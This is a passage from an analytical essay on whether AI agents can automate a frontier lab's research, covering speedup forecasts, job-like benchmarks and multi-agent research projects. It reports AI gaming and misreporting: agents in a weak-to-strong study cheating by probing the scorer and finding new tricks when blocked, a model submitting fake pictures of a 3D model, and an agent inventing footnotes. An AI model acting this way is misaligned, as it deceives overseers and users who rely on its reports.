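Some critics told Kokotajlo and Lifland that Amdahl's law rules out large multipliers. If some task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the lab can change what research it does. Suppose running experiments takes half of everyone's time and AI cannot speed that up, but it can choose much better experiments. The lab could then more than double its progress, because it would learn more from each experiment.

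The reply is sound about better choices of experiments, but it has little bearing on the SC, which is superhuman only at coding. Under this reply, the SAR's multiplier depends heavily on how much better than people an AI can be at choosing experiments, and the main evidence on that is the survey of eight friends.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) applies Amdahl's law strictly. The model has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and AI in it never automates quite all of the research. If AI has automated a share *f* of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their labour goes further by a factor of:

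1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

Automation multiplies research labour by 2 when AI has automated half the tasks and by 100 when it has automated 99%. But experiments still need chips, and METR gives labour a small weight compared with compute. With its range of weights, a hundredfold gain in labour would speed up research on the same chips by only about 1.6 to 5 times. The top of that range equals Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier for a superhuman coder (SC), but is far below their multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

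Much of the difference comes from two choices. METR deliberately leaves out superhuman research taste, and notes that takeoff could be faster if such taste makes research much more efficient. METR also assumes that some human work always remains, whereas in the AI Futures Model the automated share of coding follows a curve that would level off at 105%, so it reaches 100% along the way. METR calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. Lifland and colleagues reply that if the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which they find unrealistic.

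Other critics argue that AI progress depends mainly on computing power and much less on researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that labs pay their top researchers very highly, and that their survey respondents expected large gains from better colleagues using the same chips. High pay suggests that talent is valuable, but it cannot show how much thousands of additional top researchers would add if they all had to share the same chips.

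Forecasters also disagree about how much AI improves each time accumulated research doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implied that the value of AI's work doubles about four times. They report that Tom Davidson, who has published similar models, guessed two in 2022 and later 1.2, and that Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, expected about one or fewer. With a fixed stock of chips, takeoff speeds up only if the figure is above one. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's figure is too low because he mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results. That misses abilities the old algorithms could not have reached with any amount of compute. Such abilities are hard to measure, so the higher figure rests largely on judgement. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also warn that guesswork strongly influences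 their results.

### Which parts of a lab are in the numbers?

These estimates have no separate term for reviews, hand-overs or approvals, but they include more of a lab's work than the job title suggests.

| Feature of a lab | Treatment in the estimates |
|---|---|
| Waiting for experiments | The polls on compute; a separate input in the newer model |
| Teams sharing chips | A factor of 1.5 to 3 for the SC |
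| Too many workers on one problem | Diminishing returns to added labour |
| Sameness of AI workers | A cut in the SC and SAR multipliers |
| Retraining a model on new algorithms | Absent until August 2026 |
| Supply of data | Assumption that data improves in step with algorithms |
| Review of code and results | No separate term |
| Hand-overs between teams | No separate term |
| Approval of large training runs | No separate term |

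Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI-generated data to relieve most data shortages. Lifland later guessed that accounting properly for data limits would make his forecast dates slightly later, at least where AI-generated data proved inadequate.

The five employees in the direct survey may have accounted for review and approval indirectly, since they knew how their companies worked and could have allowed for meetings and sign-offs when they gave an overall speedup. But they were imagining fast copies of everyone, including the managers. A SAR replaces only researchers, so its lab might do research very fast but still approve work at the old speed. Suppose a project takes 50 days, including one spent waiting for a manager's decision. If everything else goes 25 times as fast, the other 49 days shrink to about two, and the one-day wait becomes about a third of the project.

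Halstead allows for such delays in his own forecast. In the August revision, he notes that real AI research has "many more steps and interacting stages" than the model, so he makes takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. He chose both numbers by judgement, and they lengthen the forecast takeoff without showing which steps would cause the delay.

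## Can an AI worker be dropped into an existing job?

The forecast speedups assume that a lab can put AI to work as soon as the AI is good enough. Companies often take years to benefit from a new technology because they first have to change how they work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that sufficiently capable AI would avoid most of this delay. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a company could hire into an existing remote job without reorganising around it.

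The agent would join the company much as a new employee does. It would read the internal documents, message colleagues, attend video calls, use the same software as everyone else and submit code for review. If assigned a project that would take a person weeks, it would complete the work on its own.

Aschenbrenner thought that the models of 2024 lacked three things:

- **Context.** He compared GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, to a clever new hire five minutes after arriving, who has not yet read the company's files or talked to the team. The same person is useful a month later. A model might catch up by taking in a very large amount of company text at once.
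- **Time to think.** Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred before it lost the thread, which is a few minutes' worth.
- **Use of a computer.** GPT-4 could exchange text with a user but could not operate ordinary programs.

AI companies have since made a lot of progress on the second and third. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by February 2026 the best models succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person around six hours. They could manage only far shorter tasks when they had to navigate a screen, but that gap has narrowed too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name scores 89.3% on tasks from OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use. Context is harder to measure because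 it differs between employers.

### Why adoption might jump

Aschenbrenner expected drop-in workers to cause a "sonic boom". Companies can earn money from weaker AI only after a lot of tedious work, such as changing procedures and building software to connect the AI to their systems. Drop-in workers could arrive before that work is finished. For example, an insurer might need three years to rebuild its claims process around a chatbot. If it could hire agents in the second year that handled the existing process, it would have little reason to finish rebuilding. Many companies would be in the same position, so the economic value of AI could rise abruptly.

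He acknowledged that this might not happen. Developers could run short of training data and end up with expert chatbots instead of coworkers, and regulation could slow adoption in fields such as medicine and law. But he did not think slow adoption outside AI research would prevent a takeoff, because AI that could do that research would be enough to start one. Takeoff therefore depends mostly on whether an agent can drop into a job at a frontier lab.

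### The job of a research engineer

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on four assumptions that he does not list. The job must keep roughly the same boundaries once AI does it, and its inputs must arrive in a form the AI can use. A newcomer must be able to learn what the job requires through onboarding, and somebody else must take responsibility for the results. The research engineer on the sparse-attention project is a useful test of all four.

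The boundaries of this job would probably move. If an agent writes the code in an hour instead of weeks, the scientist can have ten versions of sparse attention instead of one, and the bottleneck becomes choosing among them and checking their scores. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, expects something similar in his own job. If AI became better than his colleagues at preparing questions for their podcast, he writes, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He warns that people who equate a job with one task will forecast its automation too early. The boundaries of some jobs outside the labs are already shifting. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways.

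A general enough AI might be able to keep doing a job as it changed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) points out that the electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next. AI might be able to, because it has general cognitive skills. This is a good reply for an engineer whose new work still consists of reading code and results. But the lab would then have to decide who supervises the agent's new work, which is a form of reorganisation.

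Getting usable inputs is a bigger problem. A scientist's plan for a trusted engineer might be three lines long and assume that he remembers last month's failed run. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, also gave GPT-5 instructions that were on average 42% as long as the originals and left out details such as where to find data in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Later models may cope better, but the engineer also needs data and machine time from other people. A lab could give an agent the same access as an employee, but a person would have to authorise it.

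Much of a lab's work is recorded in code, messages and experiment logs, which makes it relatively easy to learn a job there by reading. But engineers also learn things that nobody writes down, such as which benchmark gives inflated scores or which kinks in a graph usually mean a bug. Ho ran into this problem when he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that he had already published. He supplied the data and examples of his group's style, then gave about forty comments over two rounds, but the result still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. He thought this was partly because the model lacked information about his preferences, which he expected to be fixable. A lab would also have a strong incentive to fix it, because it could teach one agent the job and then copy it, whereas each human recruit has to be taught separately.

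Responsibility is the hardest part to hand over. The scientist may accept a trusted engineer's result without repeating the work, but with an AI, a person usually has to check. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what that costs. Their experts needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt at it. GPT-5 took only about 4.5 minutes, 90 times less than the expert, but its work beat the expert's just 39% of the time. Suppose that a person checks every attempt and redoes the other 61%:

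Time per task: 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

Speedup: 404 ÷ 360 ≈ 1.12 times

The 90-fold advantage almost disappears because checking alone would limit the speedup to 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6 times, even if nobody had to redo the AI's work. The estimate understates the AI's advantage in some respects, since people get quicker at checking, employers also review human work, and AI work that is worse than an expert's may still be usable. But it leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes, which expert graders said made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures. In the sparse-attention project, one such mistake could spoil the lab's next large training run.

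Ho had a small scare of this kind when he asked a ChatGPT agent to transfer an article to his group's newsletter. The agent made up the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers. It did not click, and Ho stepped in. If the agent had sent it by mistake, Ho would have been responsible, even though he had delegated the copying.

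### Electric motors in factories built for steam

The history of electric power includes a drop-in replacement that worked well but made little difference for a long time. The Stanford economic historian Paul David used this example in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990) to explain why computers had not yet made the economy much more productive. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network.

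*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how steam-powered factories worked. In a typical factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines below. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

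Many of the first manufacturers to install electric motors replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the mill's shafts. Other manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

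The larger gains came when manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move them easily, and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that factories that ran on electricity often produced 20 or 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

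These changes took decades to spread. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899 and 25% in 1909. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. In the 1920s, American manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital) grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades of growth below 1%. Manufacturers had waited mainly because their old plants still worked and replacing them would not have been profitable.

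The factory case shows that a new technology can fit into an old workplace and work properly, yet deliver only a small part of its eventual benefit. An AI engineer that waits in the same queue for chips and sends its code to the same human reviewer is much like the motors in the Taftville basement. Aschenbrenner agrees that weaker AI will require a great deal of reorganisation, but unlike David, he thinks an agent able to work like a person would not.

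The case does not show that AI would take forty years to produce large gains. David and Wright give several other reasons for the boom of the 1920s. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, when large regional power companies took over from small local plants. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise industrial wages by 50 to 70% relative to other prices, and employers became more selective and kept their workers longer. Conditions for investment were also good. A frontier lab can also reorganize more easily than a factory owner could, because it can change a review rule or a queue without putting up a new building.

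The analogy may also fail because an AI worker, unlike a factory motor, can adapt. An agent could read a lab's procedures, learn to work within them and help rewrite them, which could shorten the delay considerably. Some delay might remain, because people with authority would still have to approve the new procedures, and they would have less reason to hurry if the agent coped well with the old ones. Even if an agent smoothly replaced one engineer, it would be unclear whether a lab could fill all its jobs this way and still function.

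### Tests that resemble jobs

An AI that could drop into an ordinary job should do well on tests built from real work. One such test, GDPval, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which. When OpenAI published the test in October 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons on a sample of 220 tasks. GPT-5.2 had reached parity by February 2026, but Epoch AI noted that month that the economic effects of AI were still muted.

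One explanation is the delay that David described. Patwardhan and colleagues cite him and present GDPval as an early indicator because useful technology can take years or decades to spread. The other explanation is that the test leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. The AI receives all the context in a single request, and the test excludes tasks that involve communication between people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Ho prefers this explanation and argues that benchmark designers have to choose tidy tasks because they need to grade them quickly and often.

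Later tests at Epoch AI support him. Its staff assembled tasks from their own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and required models to gather context and use tools as an employee would. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees. Slow adoption cannot explain these results, because Epoch AI's staff were trying to hand over the work, but it may explain part of the muted effect elsewhere.

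The Remote Labor Index uses larger pieces of work. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields ranging from architecture to game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI submission succeeds if a majority of three judges decide that a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Failures that year included corrupted files and a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of the next-best model in Anthropic's table.

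Better use of the models has contributed to this rise. In *AI打工大排行* (July 2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported on a round of tests in which Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%. The testers added a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent faulty work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. AI can therefore do some of the checking that takes people so long, but it was much less reliable as the final judge. When the testers let AI decide which projects had succeeded, it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of nearly three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself.

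The table compares both tests with the research engineer's job.

| Feature of the work | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Research engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Complete, in one request | A finished client brief | A short plan that changes as results come in |
| Inputs | Reference files with the request, where needed | All the files the project needs | Data and chips that other teams control |
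| Other people | None | None | The scientist, data team and infrastructure staff |
| Standard of success | An expert's preference | A reasonable client's acceptance | A result that holds up at larger scales |
| Cost of a mistake | A lower score | A lower score | Wasted chips, or a bad decision about the next model |

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects, which clients have already separated from the rest of the business so that an outsider can do them. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that required teamwork or contact with the client. In these respects, a score of 41.3% overstates how ready AI is for an engineer's job. The score may understate readiness in other respects, because many of the projects require skills in video, drawing or 3D design that a research engineer rarely uses.

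A lab could make its work more like these projects by writing fuller briefs, collecting the files in advance and agreeing on how to judge the result. Scores on this kind of work have risen fast, so these changes might let the lab hand a large share of its engineering to AI. OpenAI's research intern already works on well-defined tasks under human direction. But dividing research into such tasks is a reorganisation, because the scientist who writes the briefs takes over part of the engineer's old job.

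## Does replacing every role replace the lab?

A frontier lab that had fitted an AI agent into one job would naturally try the next job, and then the one after that. If it ended up with AI in every job, it would seem to have automated itself. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A lab's output comes from the work of its people, using its computers.
2. AI can do the work of each of those people.
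3. So AI, using the same computers, can do the work of the lab.

The fallacy of composition is the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of each part must be true of the whole. The inference is sometimes sound. If every brick in a wall is red, the wall is red. But although any one spectator at a football match can see better by standing up, nobody sees better if they all stand.

The second premise could mean that AI can do any one job while people do the others, which a company can test by trying an agent in a single job. The conclusion requires AI to do all the jobs at once. Suppose a human engineer makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 experiments, and a human reviewer catches nine of the ten, so one faulty result gets through. An AI engineer that also makes ten mistakes could replace the human engineer without changing that number, and so could an AI reviewer that catches nine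 of the human engineer's ten. But if the lab uses the same model for both jobs, the AI reviewer may miss the mistakes that the AI engineer tends to make. If it catches only five of the ten, five faulty results get through, even though each replacement passed its own trial.

A lab could avoid this trap by testing each new agent alongside the agents already at work and checking that output holds up after every replacement, including the last. Replacing roles one by one is therefore a reasonable method, but predicting the result from trials of single jobs is an error. The size of the error depends on how much of the lab's competence lies in hand-overs, routines, shared records and the ways people check one another, rather than in the individual jobs. The classic study of this kind of competence was done on a ship.

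### How a ship's crew finds its position

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, observed the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier and described it in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Near land, where a mistake can run the ship aground, half a dozen or so people shared the work of finding its position. They used sights, pencils and a paper chart, and went through the same cycle about every three minutes:

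1. The plotter, who works at the chart, chooses three landmarks, such as a lighthouse, a tower and the end of a pier.
2. The bearing recorder, who stands beside him, passes the names by telephone to two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship.
3. At the recorder's signal, the bearing takers sight the landmarks and read off each one's bearing, which is its direction in degrees from north.
4. The recorder writes the bearings in a log and reads them out to the plotter.
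5. The plotter draws a line through each landmark at the reported angle. The ship must be somewhere on every line, so its position is where the lines cross.
6. He uses the ship's course and speed to predict its next position, and chooses landmarks that should be visible from there.

Two lines would be enough to give a position. The third is a check, because three accurate lines meet at a point, while an error spreads the point into a triangle. A large triangle warns the plotter that something is wrong. The prediction is another check, and it is quick to make because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards:

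Yards covered in three minutes ≈ speed in knots × 100

At 10 knots the ship should have moved about 1,000 yards since the last position. If the new lines cross 1,500 yards away, the plotter has reason to doubt a bearing.

Nobody on the team does the whole calculation. A bearing taker knows the direction of a landmark but not the ship's position, and the plotter works out that position from landmarks he may not have looked at. The chart stores the work of surveyors nobody on board has met. Hutchins therefore treated the team and its instruments as a single system that computes the ship's position, and argued that the system's abilities differ from those of any team member.

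A list of jobs would include all six steps but would leave out much of how the team caught its errors. Sailors usually learned to take bearings before they learned to record and plot them, so whoever received a bearing knew how the sender might have got it wrong. They also shared a telephone line and could overhear one another's mistakes.

The team could even reorganise itself without a plan. As the ship was coming into harbour one day, it lost its gyrocompass, the instrument that showed the bearing takers where north was. They could now measure directions only relative to the ship's bow, and the plotter and recorder had to convert every reading:

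True bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation for the difference between magnetic and true north. At first the two men divided the arithmetic haphazardly. After about thirty bearings they settled into a stable and efficient division of labour that neither had designed. Hutchins concluded that the team had found the solution before any of its members had.

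On the open sea, however, one sailor on watch went through the whole cycle. The ship needed a team near land because the work had to be done faster than one person could manage. Hutchins's study therefore does not show that only a group can have this kind of competence. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR), originally defined as 30 times as fast as a person, might do alone some of the work that now takes a team.

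Applying Hutchins's work to AI labs is an inference rather than a published finding. A navigation team clearly resembles the sparse-attention project in that nobody sees all the evidence. But the team repeats one well-understood calculation and learns within minutes whether it went wrong, while a lab's staff may disagree about what they are trying to find out and may wait months for an answer.

### Routines and unwritten knowledge

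In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that much of a company's know-how lies in its routines, the regular ways in which its people respond to one another. An employee needs to know only what to do when a certain message or piece of work arrives. The company as a whole retains its knowledge of a routine mainly by carrying it out, and no manual fully describes it.

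Nelson and Winter also described routines as truces. People in a company have competing interests, and a settled way of doing things keeps them from having the same dispute every week. A lab's queue for chips could well be a truce of this kind. An AI that replaced a team leader could read the queue's rules without learning which ones had settled a dispute.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and METR's Ajeya Cotra discuss what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each have specific unwritten knowledge, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing a particular fault.

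Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could recover what was missing by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes. Both answers are more convincing for an AI lab than for a chip factory, because a lab owns detailed records of its own work and many of its experiments take hours and break nothing. Trial and error would be far more expensive, however, in the lab's next large training run.

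Some of what people know about one another comes from asking for help. An employee quoted by Anthropic describes a "gift economy of small favors", in which asking a colleague for help with a script also created some "mutual awareness". Claude helps faster, but the colleague no longer hears about the script. This is one person's impression, and it does not show that the research has suffered. But if a lab's staff catch errors the way Hutchins's sailors did, they may be losing some of the knowledge they need to catch them.

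### Three replies

Defenders of role milestones can reply that the definition of a SAR already covers this. A SAR does the whole job of the best human researcher, and researchers hand over results, read shared records and check one another's work. An AI that was bad at these things could not do the job at the required speed, so it would not be a SAR. A SAR might be somewhat worse than people at a few activities, but not by enough to delay the rest of its work. Where it was only as good as a person, it would still be 30 times as fast. On this view, anyone who points to a bottleneck has shown only that the SAR has not been built yet.

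The reply is logically sound, but it makes the date harder to defend instead of the speedup. A forecaster has to use the same definition of a SAR for both. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that humans alone would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a SAR. If a SAR must be able to handle everything that could hold up a lab's research, including work far from a machine-learning specialist's expertise, four years may be too short. If it needs only the skills that the word "researcher" suggests, four years may be enough, but the forecast 25-fold speedup becomes harder to defend.

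A defender might accept the broad definition and still expect the SAR soon. An AI able to do the best researcher's job would probably be good at learning from few examples, so it could pick up unfamiliar work as a new employee does. Toner and colleagues report a disagreement on a closely related question at the Georgetown workshop. Some participants found it self-evident that an AI highly capable at AI research would succeed at many other tasks, while others expected developers would first have to gather data and adapt the AI to each new field. Even the broad definition leaves out the managers who approve the research.

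Another reply is that AI workers could work within the structure that people have built. Companies survive when employees leave because the code, logs and review rules remain, and newcomers learn the rest. Agents could learn the same way, and a lab could copy an agent that had learned a job well.

The comparison is fair if the lab replaces its people slowly. A company that loses a tenth of its staff every year still has the other nine tenths to pass on its habits, but a lab that replaced everyone within a month would have nobody left to ask. It might not discover that a habit was important until the last person who practised it had gone, as in Lee's example. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would learn its job from colleagues, but he did not say what would happen once all the colleagues were drop-in workers too.

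The remaining reply is that AI may not need the old division of labor. A satellite receiver gives a ship's position continuously without bearing takers or a recorder, so most of the cooperation that Hutchins described is now needed only as a backup. In a lab, a single agent might plan an experiment, write the code and interpret the scores, which would eliminate the hand-overs between scientist and engineer.

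This works well for arrangements that exist because one person can do and remember only so much, but less well for those that guard against error, since an agent that plans, runs and judges its own experiment has nobody to question it. Accepting this reply also means abandoning the original argument. If a lab needs a new structure, the date when AI can fill the old jobs is a poor guide to when the lab will run without people. That could happen earlier, because some old jobs turn out to be unnecessary, or later, because designing the new structure takes time.

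### Two imaginary labs

Suppose exact digital copies with the same memories replace everyone at a lab overnight. The copies work at normal human speed and have the same access to the computers. The scientist's copy still knows which engineer to trust, and the managers' copies remember the dispute that led to the current queue for chips, so the lab's output should hardly change.

A lab's knowledge must therefore be in its people, its records and tools, and the way they fit together. The composition argument works in this case, but only because the copies keep everything they know about one another. An AI that only met each job description would start without that knowledge.

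The case also matters for the forecasts, because one of Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates of the SAR's multiplier starts from a lab that has replaced its researchers and engineers with digital copies of them. The copies already have the lab's habits and trust one another, so the estimate allows no time for building either. The SARs that later replace the copies in the calculation would have to learn those habits or invent new ones.

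Now suppose that copies of the lab's best researcher replace everybody. At first, none of them would know how to repair the computer cluster or negotiate with a chip supplier. Over the following months they could specialise, and they might cooperate unusually well because each would understand how the others think. But they would be poor at checking one another's work. If the original researcher tends to misread a certain kind of graph, every copy will too, and if she thinks sparse attention is a dead end, none of them will test it.

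Copies of an AI model would start with much broader knowledge than copies of one person, since developers train models on far more text than anyone could read. Missing skills would therefore be a smaller problem, and the definitional reply also covers them, because an AI without those skills would not qualify as a SAR. Shared blind spots are harder to rule out by definition, because they belong to the group and a test of one agent against one human researcher would not reveal them. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted that their reduction for sameness was a guess.

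A lab could reduce the problem by mixing models from different developers or giving copies different instructions and experience. Researchers have begun to test how well these measures work.

### Nine copies and an open problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supply the answers. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method closes:

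Share of gap closed = (new model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher got 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80% with correct training data, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

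Each agent worked separately, but shared its findings on a forum, uploaded its code for the others and sent its predictions to an automatic scorer. Without separate starting directions, the nine copies soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own outputs. When each copy got a different, loosely worded direction, the group explored more widely, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Copies of one model do tend to produce similar ideas, but here a short instruction to each helped a great deal. The way the instructions were written also mattered. In an earlier trial, Wen and colleagues had Claude draw up a large pool of specific ideas in advance, but the ideas clustered again and the agents did much worse.

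Other trials during the system's development are relevant to whether AI should copy a human structure. A fixed workflow, in which agents had to propose an idea, plan, write code, test, train and analyse in that order, did worse than no workflow. Agents had to run full-scale training even when a quick experiment could have shown that the idea rested on a false assumption. Shared records worked best when every agent had a full copy of the group's findings in its own workspace. Agents that had to search a database missed results they did not know to look for. The full copies resemble the sailors' shared telephone line, which let them hear things they had not asked about. Wen and colleagues did not confirm these results at full scale.

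Anthropic wrote of the project that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played", while noting that people also chose the problem and created the scoring method. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes the sentence as an early sign that labs may soon hand decisions to AI. The paper separates the handover of research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. It then divides decisions into setting directions and authorising major steps, such as a costly training run. By these categories, the project is mainly evidence about doing the work. The agents chose their own experiments, but within limits people had set.

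People also had to review the results, because the agents cheated. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On a set of programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of solving the problem they were given. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new data. They tested two of the best ideas this way, and one worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics.

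Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' ideas in Anthropic's production training system, on the much larger model Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied the method poorly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's judgements. Either way, the agents' success did not carry over to the stage that matters most to a lab, when the lab decides what goes into a real model.

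### Ten thousand agents and a proof

A much larger group of agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The group had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first ones. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

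The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens:

130 billion tokens ÷ 2.7 million messages ≈ 48,000 tokens per message

That is eight hours of thinking per message at the 100 tokens a minute that Aschenbrenner assumed for human thought. The agents seem to have worked mostly alone and occasionally reported to one another. OpenAI has not said how far a single agent would have got with the same number of tokens, so it is hard to judge how much exchanging messages helped.

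OpenAI's staff made several decisions that the head of a research institute might make:

- They chose the problems after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions to which Navier–Stokes belongs.
- They told some groups to prove that smooth flows never break down, and others to prove that they can.
- When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents there from other problems and gave them the new result.
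- They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights and pass them between groups. The group that succeeded had received such guidance.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which fits this list.

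There is also a dispute about what OpenAI's staff knew when they made these choices. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related questions with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method reached OpenAI, whose researchers then used a single prompt to get a model to finish the work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. It acknowledges that the pair had already solved a different version of the problem, for fluids without viscosity.

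The dispute does not affect the proof, which Lean has checked. But even by OpenAI's account, news from outside the company helped its staff decide which problem the agents should work on. Knowing which problems are ready to be solved is a large part of research taste, and a lab gets some of that knowledge from gossip.

### The enzyme search

Biologists raised the question of human guidance more directly about a discovery that Anthropic announced later the same month. Bassi's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026) explains that the company's researchers had prompted about 950 agents to search a very large DNA database. In viruses that infect bacteria, the agents found an unknown set of enzymes next to repeated stretches of DNA like those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Nobody yet knew what the enzymes did. Anthropic's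 *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says the agents found them "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had reached essentially the same finding and had shared its unpublished work with Claude. The team had been studying the enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested, according to Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial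 intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The phrase "high-level direction" is too vague to show how much the agents contributed. It could mean that someone asked them to look for anything unusual in viral DNA, or to look near a certain family of enzymes for CRISPR-like repeats. The second request would contain much of the discovery. To judge this, an outsider would need the prompts and a record of every time a person chose between leads. The search is still good evidence that a large group of agents can look through a huge body of data, but weak evidence that such a group can run a biology lab. Anthropic's human scientists do all the lab work, and experiments are the most likely way to find out what the enzymes do.

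### Were these tasks unusually easy to divide and check?

Toner and colleagues describe a sceptical view that the research tasks AI has automated so far are unusually easy to define and assess. If so, fast progress on these tasks means that AI sooner reaches the ones it cannot do. The three projects partly fit this view. The table compares the projects with the last decision in the sparse-attention project, whether to use the new method in the next large model.

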